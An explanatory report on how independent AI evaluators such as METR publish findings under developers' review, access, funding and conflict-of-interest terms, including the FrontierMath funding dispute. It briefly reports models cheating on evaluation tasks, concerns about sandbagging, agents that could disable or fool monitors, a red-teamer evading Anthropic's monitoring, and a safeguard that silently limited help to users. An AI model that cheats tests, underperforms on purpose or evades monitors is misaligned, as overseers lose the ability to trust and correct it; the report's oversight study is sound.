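# Publishing AI Safety Findings Without the Developer's Prior Review: Norms, Incentives and Credibility

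## What is prior lab review, and which research is published without it?

A developer, or lab, is a company that builds and releases advanced AI models. Developers test their models, and independent groups test many of the same models and publish what they find. An independent group is an outside organisation or academic team that studies a developer's models or practices. Prior lab review is any arrangement under which the developer sees an outsider's report before the public does. The developer's role in such a report ranges from none to a contractual power to stop publication.

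METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has worked near both ends of that range. In June 2025 it published an evaluation of models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). The models were already publicly available, so METR could run them with the same access as any other user. METR labels this evaluation "No company involvement" in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, a page that lists its evaluations.

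A year later, OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. METR received things that ordinary users do not get: a "railfree" version (judging by its name, one without the usual guardrails), answers to a questionnaire about risk, and the raw chain of thought, the text a model produces while working towards an answer. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report, as METR (2026) disclosed at the start of it.

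METR detected more cheating on its test tasks than it had in any public model run on the same set-up. The cheating also made METR's main measurement unreliable. That measurement is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it came to about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 if it counted as success. METR published these unfavourable findings and wrote that OpenAI's review had changed none of its conclusions. But the contract allowed OpenAI to block any conclusion about risk that rested on non-public information. METR had relied on an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

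### Degrees of developer involvement

Between no involvement and an approval right lie several weaker powers.

| Degree | What the developer may do | Who has the last word | What the public can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Read the report when everyone else does | The authors | Corrections that only the developer could supply; time to fix a hazard before it becomes public |
| Courtesy draft | Read a copy shortly before publication, as notice | The authors | Little from the text, though the developer gains time to prepare its public response |
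| Right of reply | Answer the finding, in the report or beside it | The authors on the finding, the developer on its answer | Some speed, if the authors wait for the answer |
| Accuracy check | Point out factual errors | The authors | True claims that the authors drop or soften to avoid a dispute |
| Redaction right | Remove specified information, usually confidential or hazardous | The developer on that information, the authors on the rest | Evidence that would let others check a conclusion |
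| Approval right | Stop the report or any part of it | The developer | The entire finding, and any sign that it existed |

The biggest difference is between the accuracy check and the redaction right, because the redaction right gives the developer, rather than the authors, the final decision over some of the text. Everyday descriptions can obscure this difference. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's review of outside work as a check on confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the contract excerpts published with the post require OpenAI's written approval before an assessor publishes, so OpenAI, not the assessor, decides whether a disputed claim is accurate.

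Actual arrangements often combine several degrees of review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. None of the four companies could veto the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information. Each also received a courtesy draft a week ahead, after which METR made minor corrections. METR added a redaction summary statement, its own account of whether the removed material mattered to its conclusions. Each company also had the option of a silent exit, which meant leaving before publication without the public being told. This option let a company keep its own results out of the report but gave it no say over anyone's wording.

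One developer may also apply different degrees of review to different groups, so knowing that a group works with that developer tells a reader very little about who controls the text. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to get its approval before publishing, lets a middle tier of evaluators publish without permission, and keeps only a right to redact narrow categories of information from METR's reports.

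### Who does the research

Specialist evaluators, most of them nonprofits, do much of the testing for severe risks. METR measures what AI agents can do and whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research tests for scheming, which is the covert pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. Redwood Research works on containing models that may not be trustworthy. Palisade Research demonstrates hazardous behaviour in current models, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave.

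Commercial testers work alongside them. Irregular, a security company, assessed GPT-5 for OpenAI, and Anthropic has taken on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator.

University teams test models and debate the rules for testing them. In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton held a workshop on outside evaluation with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) reports that the keynote speaker, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, objected to a standard practice in which companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

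Government institutes bring expertise that private groups mostly lack. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the American and British institutes with deep knowledge of cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) lists ten members of an international network founded in November 2024, including Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the European Union.

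### Independence of funding, agenda and publication

A group's funding is independent when the developer does not pay for its work. Its agenda is independent when the group chooses what to study and how, and its publishing is independent when the group decides what to release. People often treat these as the same thing, but a group can have one kind of independence without the others.

METR is largely independent financially. It is funded by donations, takes no money from AI companies and says on its website that it cannot accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. Even so, it did not have the final say over its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

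OpenAI has its outside assessors "apply their own methods" to a particular capability, so they have more freedom over their methods than their subject. It offers all of them compensation, in money or in credits for using its models, and reviews what they publish. Some decline the compensation, and OpenAI says that payment never depends on the result.

Researchers can also accept a developer's support and still publish without its approval. One contract excerpt that OpenAI made public allows this for non-commercial academic results, if they come from a generally available version of its technology. An assessor who accepted OpenAI's credits would keep that freedom, but would lose it for results from an unreleased model. Because the restriction depends on the source of the results, one group could need approval for some findings in a project and not for others.

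A developer can also withdraw resources other than money. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Under this definition, they also need the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the institutional continuity to keep doing so. The paper treats a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls, and a developer's free credits as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the developer can take them back. METR relies on both donations and a significant amount of free model usage from companies.

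Adan and colleagues examined twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by the international network. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, staff of Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that the Kenyan staff ran any model themselves. Across the African projects, groups that controlled a test's design but not the infrastructure were never more than partly independent. This is partly a matter of definition, because Adan and colleagues count the ability to run tests as part of independence. The Kenyan case still illustrates how a group can write tests but be unable to rerun them if it doubts the results.

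### What makes a finding unwelcome

Developers tend to describe outside assessment as a source of confirmation. *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists confirming a developer's safety claims first among the uses of third-party assessment, ahead of adding methodological independence and supplementing the developer's expertise. An unwelcome finding is one that harms the developer's interests. Evidence of a dangerous capability may delay a release while the company adds safeguards. Evidence that its controls fail may embarrass it or give legislators a reason to regulate. A finding may also contradict what the company has told the public.

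In the autumn of 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock-market listing, METR contradicted one of the company's public risk reports. It had compared the report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" in Anthropic's AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A company may therefore accept the substance of a finding but still be troubled by its timing, its audience or its effect on investors.

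Favourable findings need the same independence to be credible. METR also judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and it was somewhat reassured by OpenAI's success in catching the model's misbehaviour. Those judgements relied partly on benchmark scores and incident reports that OpenAI had shared with METR. Readers can give them full weight only if they have some confidence that METR could have published the opposite conclusion from the same material, and OpenAI formally had the power to prevent that.

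### The exchange of access for terms

Evaluators accept such terms because they cannot answer some questions without inside access, such as whether a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose when it detects a test. A low score looks the same whether the model failed or held back. For GPT-5, METR used an automated monitor to review the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances about how misleading the results could be. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that the monitoring helped the group judge strategic underperformance unlikely and exposed many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the checklist raised METR's confidence in the measurements.

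Another question is what a model could do if someone removed its safeguards. OpenAI let biosafety and cybersecurity testers run GPT-5 both with and without its safety mitigations, so that refusals would not hide an underlying ability. A third question concerns events inside the company, which testing a released product cannot reveal. METR used about eleven weeks of internal data and interviews with employees to estimate how quickly Anthropic's development was accelerating. It concluded that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

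The developer holds all of this material and sets conditions for lending it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic gives its reasons: some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators, who give the public evidence and reasoned conclusions instead of the information itself. METR agrees in part, and has called it very reasonable for a developer to check outside reports for accidental leaks of intellectual property. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that other researchers and evaluators are more worried that leading labs could gain too much influence over independent reviews by restricting publication and controlling access.

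Deep access can therefore leave the evaluator better informed while the public has to take more on trust. Anthropic's redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of acceleration. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. When METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents in the summer of 2026, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

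Some of a developer's influence doesn't come from a contract. METR took no payment from the companies involved in its *Frontier Risk Report*, but it wrote that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Many careful authors would cut such claims anyway, but METR listed the omissions among the limits on the report's accountability.

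### Research that developers do not see first

Researchers can publish without review when they need nothing that the developer can withhold, most clearly when they test released models. At the 2024 workshop, Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said that when he found flaws in AI models, he did little more than write the paper and upload it. He wanted better norms because it was often unclear whom to tell when a flaw affected both the model's developer and every company that built on the model.

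Critics can also work from public documents alone. In June 2026 they objected to a safeguard described in the system card (the technical account that a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Fable and Mythos models. The safeguard would detect requests aimed at developing frontier language models and limit the help given, without notifying the user. Willison (2026) recorded on his blog that Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible in Fable 5. Groups that grade companies' safety practices also work largely from the outside, though they may invite the companies to contribute. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025) let each company describe its practices to the expert panel that would judge them. This is close to a right of reply, except that the company responds before it knows the panel's verdict.

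Access to unreleased models comes with conditions, so outsiders do not necessarily have the most freedom when examining the developers they study most closely. METR's list of model evaluations has fifteen entries from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve are labelled "Partnership", including every entry for an OpenAI or Anthropic model. The other three are for models from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Readers cannot tell from the label alone what the developer could see or change.

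## Who chooses what independent groups study, and who pays for it?

Independent groups usually choose their own topics, but they need funding and, for many questions, access from a developer. A lack of either can leave a topic unstudied even if no one forbids it.

METR's recent work shows how much a developer's cooperation matters. From January to early November 2026, *Updates*, METR's running list of posts, included eight reviews or tests of a particular company's models or safety systems, six concerning Anthropic and two concerning OpenAI. The list leaves out some larger projects, such as the *Frontier Risk Report*, which also covered Google and Meta. But the pattern fits the market that Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, where outside evaluations typically happen because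 a developer has agreed to or commissioned them. Because evaluators often have more to criticise at a company that admits them, a company that keeps them out may look safer than it is.

The need for access can also influence how a group designs a study. METR offered companies a silent exit from the *Frontier Risk Report* partly to keep good relations with them.

A group that depends on one developer's fees has a financial reason to keep that client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. They say Andersen ignored signs of fraud.

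A developer's free computing credits make some projects cheaper than others, because they normally pay for work on its own models but not on its rivals'. Replacing these credits is expensive. In July 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave $600,000 for computing alone to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures AI progress, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*.

Staff may also have personal ties to developers. Koivula and Tlaie point out that evaluators who used to work for a developer may hold shares they cannot yet sell, and that others may later take a job at a company they once assessed. Such evaluators might avoid a damaging topic or soften a conclusion without any instruction from the company.

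### METR's rules on money and conflicts

METR refuses developers' money for its risk assessments, which include reviews of developers' own risk reports and evaluations of frontier models, according to its *Featured Research*. METR's *Why donate?* also rules out gifts from developers' employees, including donations made "at the direction of" an employee. That wording presumably covers donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose holders recommend where the money goes.

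METR's earlier rule was looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote around 2025 in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, a set of forum posts, that METR was open to donations from individual lab employees, except senior decision-makers, as long as such donations made up less than half of its funding. Employees of the companies METR assesses could therefore in principle have supplied nearly half of its budget.

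METR can now afford to be stricter. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months. Its supporters include The Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and many individuals. The same rule would cost a group with fewer donors much more.

Rules on donations cannot remove every conflict of interest. METR commits to mitigating conflicts where possible and to disclosing any unmitigated ones in the relevant assessment. This leaves readers to decide how much a disclosed conflict matters.

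The clearest remaining tie is METR's supply of free tokens (the units of text in which companies measure model use), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes listed free access among METR's conflicting incentives and noted that several labs provided it continuously, even when METR was not evaluating a specific model. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement in which METR said that it had received non-public access and computing credits but did not yet have formal arrangements or access commitments. Without such commitments, the companies were free to withdraw both.

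METR could presumably spend some of its new money on tokens, but it cannot buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records.

### Fees, grants and government money

Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks clients to pay the market price for its work. In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that their field should model itself on larger, established industries.

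Apollo tries to control the resulting conflict with rules about money. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and it bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from working on its evaluation. It also refuses separate grants and investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Without this last rule, a developer could pay a fixed fee for a report and then reward a favorable one with a grant.

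Evaluators paid a fixed fee can still hope for another contract. Kalkar and colleagues compare paid evaluation to the credit rating business before the financial crisis of 2008, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. The comparison is imperfect because banks needed high ratings to sell their securities, whereas most AI developers can still release a model without a favourable outside report. The pressure on evaluators would grow if laws or customers began to require such a report.

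Commercial testers may have other services to sell to the same client. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. They draw on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars financial auditors in the United States from providing certain other services to the companies they audit. The issue is especially relevant to Accenture, Anthropic's new evaluator, because its main business is consulting.

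Epoch AI is funded by paid projects and donations. It has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and with investment firms such as Bridgewater. Before accepting a project, it considers whether it will have full editorial independence and can publish the results. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that its donors do not subsidise its clients.

Epoch's philanthropic income comes overwhelmingly from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which accounts for about $48 million of the roughly $50 million in large donations for which Epoch discloses an amount. This money makes Epoch less dependent on contracts with developers, but much more dependent on one grantmaker's priorities.

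Philanthropic funders can also have ties to the industry. Jaan Tallinn, who gave Epoch $600,000 in January 2025, was an early investor in Anthropic. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, reasoning that gains would give it more to spend in the scenarios where its work matters most. That may be a sensible hedge, but it gives Epoch a financial stake in the industry it measures.

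Governments are another source of income. The UK's AI Security Institute is one of METR's funders, and METR earns a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Epoch has advised the same European office and a British government department. Government money does not depend on a developer's goodwill, but it can come with its own restrictions. Epoch says it cannot always publish the results of some projects, such as government work on sensitive topics.

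### The FrontierMath dispute

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a test of unpublished mathematics problems created by more than 60 mathematicians, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch kept the problems private so that models could not learn the answers in training. Models such as GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had scored below 2%. OpenAI's o3 scored just over 25% in the company's December demonstration, Fortune (2025) reported.

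Epoch revealed on 20 December, the day of that demonstration, that OpenAI had supported the creation of the test. The dispute began the following month, when a contractor using the name Meemi posted a complaint on the forum LessWrong. *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025) covers the dispute.

In the post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the contractor wrote that Epoch still had not told its contractors about the funding on 20 December, and that some of the benchmark paper's named authors had probably not known either. Most people involved thought that the questions and answers would stay fully private and that only Epoch would run the test. The contractor had heard second-hand that OpenAI could see the answers, and knew of no agreement that prevented the company from training on them.

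Epoch confirmed the central complaint. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that the contract with OpenAI had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. He conceded that Epoch should have negotiated harder for permission to tell the contributors. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement with OpenAI about training.

*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, by Epoch, says that OpenAI commissioned 300 questions and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and solutions except for a set of 50, which Epoch held back so that it could check a model's abilities independently.

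People who compared o3 with rival models did not know that OpenAI had paid for the test and could study most of it in advance. The mathematicians had no chance to decide whether to help a company improve its models. OpenAI's funding and access do not show that it trained o3 on the problems or that the model's score was wrong.

Epoch promised to be more open with contributors and the public, and now commits to disclosing industry sponsorship and agreements that give companies access to data. It has continued to work for OpenAI, and its funding page lists two projects from 2026, an audit of FrontierMath's data and a verifier for a related set of open problems. Philanthropic funders have also paid for parts of the work, including $70,000 from Coefficient Giving to improve the benchmark.

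The dispute also shows that a disclosure policy is of little use if a contract overrides it. Epoch had already given up the right to name its funder by the time the mathematicians might have asked who was paying. A group therefore has to get permission to disclose its funder before it signs the contract.

### Shared beliefs about AI risk

A group that takes no money from a developer can still have strong reasons to prefer some findings over others. METR's mission is to provide evidence "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes", and Apollo aims to reduce or prevent the development of AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. People with these aims may look harder for danger than for evidence of safety. Donors who share these aims may also lose interest in a group that repeatedly finds little danger.

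The same beliefs are common among developers' employees. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Miranda Bogen and others at the Center for Democracy & Technology, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and these employees. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk. Bogen and her co-authors warn that this could create an ideological "monoculture" and weaken scrutiny.

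A monoculture could bias research in several ways. Evaluators might exaggerate the risks that brought them into the field, or trust developers' staff too much because they think alike. They might also neglect harms that neither group finds important. Kalkar and colleagues are most concerned about this neglect. They argue that the focus on catastrophic risk leaves schools, employers and other organisations with little evidence about the AI products they use. Kalkar and colleagues have an interest in this argument, since two of the four authors organise a forum for testing AI in real-world conditions, the kind of work they want to expand.

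Evaluators can disclose financial interests more easily than beliefs. An evaluator who owns shares can report them and withdraw from a project, but there is no comparable threshold for when an opinion is strong enough to require either step. A rule against strong opinions would also exclude many of the people who know the subject best. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators will have values, and ask only that these values not determine the findings in advance. They say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts need more research.

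Some of their proposals would still help. Before testing, evaluators would record their question, their methods and the evidence they would require. They would explain any later changes and report exploratory results separately from planned ones. No evaluator would earn more for a favourable result or for finding more failures. These rules would make it harder to adjust a test until it produced the expected answer, but would do less to prevent a biased choice of question.

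Groups worried about AI sometimes publish results that complicate their case. METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source software developers and found that they systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped them. A group interested only in making AI look powerful would have had little reason to publicise this. The result is evidence that METR reports its findings honestly, but one result cannot show whether its overall choice of topics is balanced.

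### Careers and the shortage of evaluators

AI companies employ many of the people best qualified to evaluate them, and some have left to speak more freely. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for highly capable AI, resigned in October 2024. He said the company was so prominent, and reviewed its publications from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on all the topics he considered important. He also thought it was hard to be impartial about an organisation while working there. He now works at AVERI, which promotes independent AI auditing. Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, publishes his own newsletter, Clear-Eyed AI.

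Former employees know how a developer works and which questions to ask. They may also still have shares in the company, friends there and confidentiality obligations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing in either direction. But these would temporarily exclude some of the most knowledgeable candidates when evaluators are already scarce.

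Barnes called the difficulty of hiring researchers and engineers METR's central constraint. METR competes with AI companies for these people, and on its *Careers* page it offers base salaries "competitive with top AI labs". Good pay makes it easier for staff to stay independent, but an evaluator then needs large donations to employ even a small team. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, apart from its leadership.

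Projects can be very small. One METR employee spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its AI agents. For a similar test at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research each supplied one person. Both projects found new vulnerabilities. A small team can therefore produce useful results, but it cannot check many companies at once.

Kalkar and colleagues describe a wider shortage of qualified evaluators. The pool is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff and contractors, and nobody yet has the criteria or institutions to certify AI evaluators. Leading labs release a new model about every two months on average, and some have given outside evaluators very little time. A small group that agrees to test a model before release has to work to the developer's schedule and may have to postpone its own research.

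### Auditors whom the developer does not choose

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, in which outside experts with secure access to non-public information check a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, and report their confidence using four assurance levels. The lowest level corresponds to the best of current practice and relies heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the technical methods for this do not yet exist.

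To protect auditors' independence, Brundage and colleagues would require them to disclose financial relationships, and would use standard contract terms to stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. The 48 authors include staff from METR, Apollo, Transluce and Epoch, so some of the people recommending more outside assessment are employed by groups that could gain from it.

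As an alternative, Koivula and Tlaie propose that leading AI companies each contribute to a common fund, perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. The two authors estimated in 2025 that this would be $10 million to $50 million per company, similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent nonprofit would administer the fund and use it to select and pay the assessors. Assessors who worked with a single company would rotate after a set period.

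The companies could stop paying into a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, to start the fund, and industry would help define who qualifies as an assessor. Pooling the money would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator, but developers might still agree on methods that suit them all.

Kalkar and colleagues would make the payments compulsory. A separate fund administrator would choose evaluators for their competence first and compare prices only among qualified bidders. A developer could object to an evaluator who had a documented conflict of interest or lacked qualifications, but could not pick a replacement. Some of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use.

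Their plan borrows from several existing arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses or does the work | Limit as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight of financial auditors in the United States | Public companies and broker-dealers, through compulsory fees | A national board inspects the auditors | The fees pay for the board; companies still hire their own auditors |
| Drug review in the United States | Drug companies, through compulsory fees | The Food and Drug Administration | The agency reviews the results of the companies' own trials |
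| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | A reviewer whom the regulator or the firm appoints | The firm sometimes chooses its own reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through an irrevocable trust | Board members under contract to the trust | The board relies on Meta to add money |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Separate research and review committees | It depends on continued support from both |

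No arrangement in the table has everything Kalkar and colleagues want. Drug review comes closest on payment, because a company cannot take its fee to a more lenient agency. The Health Effects Institute is a better model for open-ended research, because it does not let its government or industry sponsors take part in evaluating projects.

A compulsory fund would also take a long time to build. Most of the bodies in the proposal do not exist or have no authority over AI, and many evaluation methods have not been shown to measure what they are meant to measure. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a profitable evaluation industry could reduce its work to checklists. They suggest that the body overseeing evaluators may need protection from political shifts and government salary limits. Illinois will require large developers to have annual audits by financially independent auditors from 2028, which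 leaves little time to train those auditors.

Even a well-run fund would mainly pay for research on questions set by others. Under Kalkar and colleagues' plan, lawmakers would decide which risks required evaluation, and standards bodies would define what evaluators tested for. Developers could no longer choose their auditors, but a researcher who suspected a problem outside the official standards would probably still need a donor.

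## What can developers see, change or block when they grant special access?

A group that wants to study an unreleased model or a company's internal records has to negotiate with the developer. Terms have generally become more favourable to evaluators since 2023, but not steadily. In May 2026 METR published a report that no company had the right to approve, but a month later it agreed to give a company the right to approve another report.

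### The 2023 pilots

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). It tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and later described this work as informal pilots of an audit, or research collaborations. It did all of this work under non-disclosure agreements, and says it had no "right or responsibility" to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

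If the team had found something alarming, it could not have warned the public without permission. It also had no duty to warn anyone, and there was no formal expectation that its results would influence a release decision.

The team's access was also limited. OpenAI let ARC use several early versions of GPT-4 but not the released version, and ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further, for instance to bring out hidden abilities). OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that the released version could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and that weakness in such areas had helped limit the earlier versions' power-seeking abilities. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the model's risky capabilities.

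METR lists a report on both models dated 17 March 2023, so some account of the work became public. METR has since asked people not to say that it audited either model.

### Confidentiality and accuracy review

By 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had recommended that developers give outside assessors "only the minimum information necessary", under confidentiality agreements, once the assessors had shown that they could protect it.

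For reviews of a company's whole safety argument, the forum favoured repeated rounds of feedback between reviewer and developer. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it also lets the developer answer criticism before the reviewer has reached a conclusion. The forum listed "protocols for sharing findings" as future work, so publication still depended on individual contracts.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. At least one defines confidential information broadly enough to include the assessor's work product and the terms of the agreement. An assessor bound by this wording would need permission to publish the confidentiality clause.

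One excerpt treats a model as non-public if OpenAI has not released it by the assessor's proposed publication date. After launch, results from the released version no longer count as non-public, but the same excerpt still requires OpenAI's written approval for any publication. Results from versions that OpenAI never releases, such as one that answers harmful requests, remain confidential. Another excerpt ends confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then OpenAI will probably have replaced the model several times.

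The kind of testing also affects who writes the public account. Outside organisations that run their own tests may write their own reports. OpenAI says it reviewed some of these for confidentiality and accuracy, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1. When OpenAI asked biologists and other specialists to probe a model, they scored its answers in structured surveys, and OpenAI described the results in its system cards.

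OpenAI was more open about criticism of its methods for gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. It had fine-tuned the models adversarially to estimate the worst a malicious user could do with them, and asked outsiders to review the experiments. OpenAI then recorded which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR published its own summary of the review in October 2025, so readers could see where the company and its reviewers had disagreed.

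METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest example of how OpenAI uses its approval right. METR said that OpenAI's review did not change the report's tone or conclusions, and that METR could freely publish anything that depended only on information that had become public. This suggests that OpenAI used its power lightly, but METR gave this assurance in the same post that OpenAI had to approve. Communications staff were also involved, and because their usual job is to protect a company's reputation, it is harder to treat the review as simply a search for trade secrets.

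In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says that assessors increasingly need to disclose which system they tested, what tools and resources it had, how they drew out its abilities and how they checked the results. This information lets readers judge the quality of a test, but they would also need to know the terms of the report's approval to judge its independence.

Contracts can limit a study before there is anything to publish. After security incidents during outside cyber tests in 2026, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on the scope of such tests, when evaluators may connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards, and when they must stop. Such rules have good safety reasons, but they also affect what evaluators can discover, so a group negotiating for access has to consider which tests it may run as well as its right to publish.

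### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has also had METR review its own risk reports. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, in which it argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. A reviewer with both drafts can see what is withheld from the public and judge whether the argument still works without it.

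In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, again from an unredacted copy, and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR published two versions of its review, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers could therefore see how the reviewer's text had changed, which they usually can't when a developer comments on a draft in private.

Two months later METR published an unwelcome verdict on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026. METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion about automated R&D, the use of AI to carry out AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that it is hard to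 get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Cooperation with Anthropic evidently did not prevent METR from publishing a negative judgement. But much of METR's criticism concerned an argument that Anthropic had already made public, so readers could compare the two texts. They cannot do this when an evaluator reports facts that only it and the company have seen.

### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 depended heavily on facts of that kind. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents inside the four companies start running without permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March and included unreleased models.

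Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about the model's capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast development was progressing. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that companies privately reported incidents in which their agents had misbehaved. METR combined this material with its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of them to hack METR's infrastructure.

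METR then prepared a private report for each company. The company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report from what remained. A company could, for example, stop METR from publishing how many times an agent had evaded its monitors, but it could not order METR to call the monitors effective.

The companies' comments on the courtesy draft, sent a week before publication, led METR to add some information as well as make minor corrections.

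The companies' strongest remaining power was to withdraw without the public finding out. A company could do this at any time until it approved the inclusion of some of its non-public information in the public report. Because METR prepared the private reports before that approval, a company could apparently learn what METR thought of it before deciding whether to withdraw. All four companies named in the public report stayed, but readers cannot know whether another company took part and left. Such a departure could leave a gap in the public record even if the report itself is accurate.

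The companies could also ask METR to anonymise non-public information, and METR itself tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. This must have made companies more willing to take part, since none would want to look worse than its rivals for having been open. But it also withheld useful information. METR found that the companies' monitoring systems varied in quality and that people or agents could disable or fool them, but it did not say whose were worst, which a customer or regulator would want to know.

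METR did publish some criticism of Anthropic. The employee who tested the company's monitoring system played the part of a misbehaving AI and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if Anthropic had also been monitoring the employee's notes and brainstorming.

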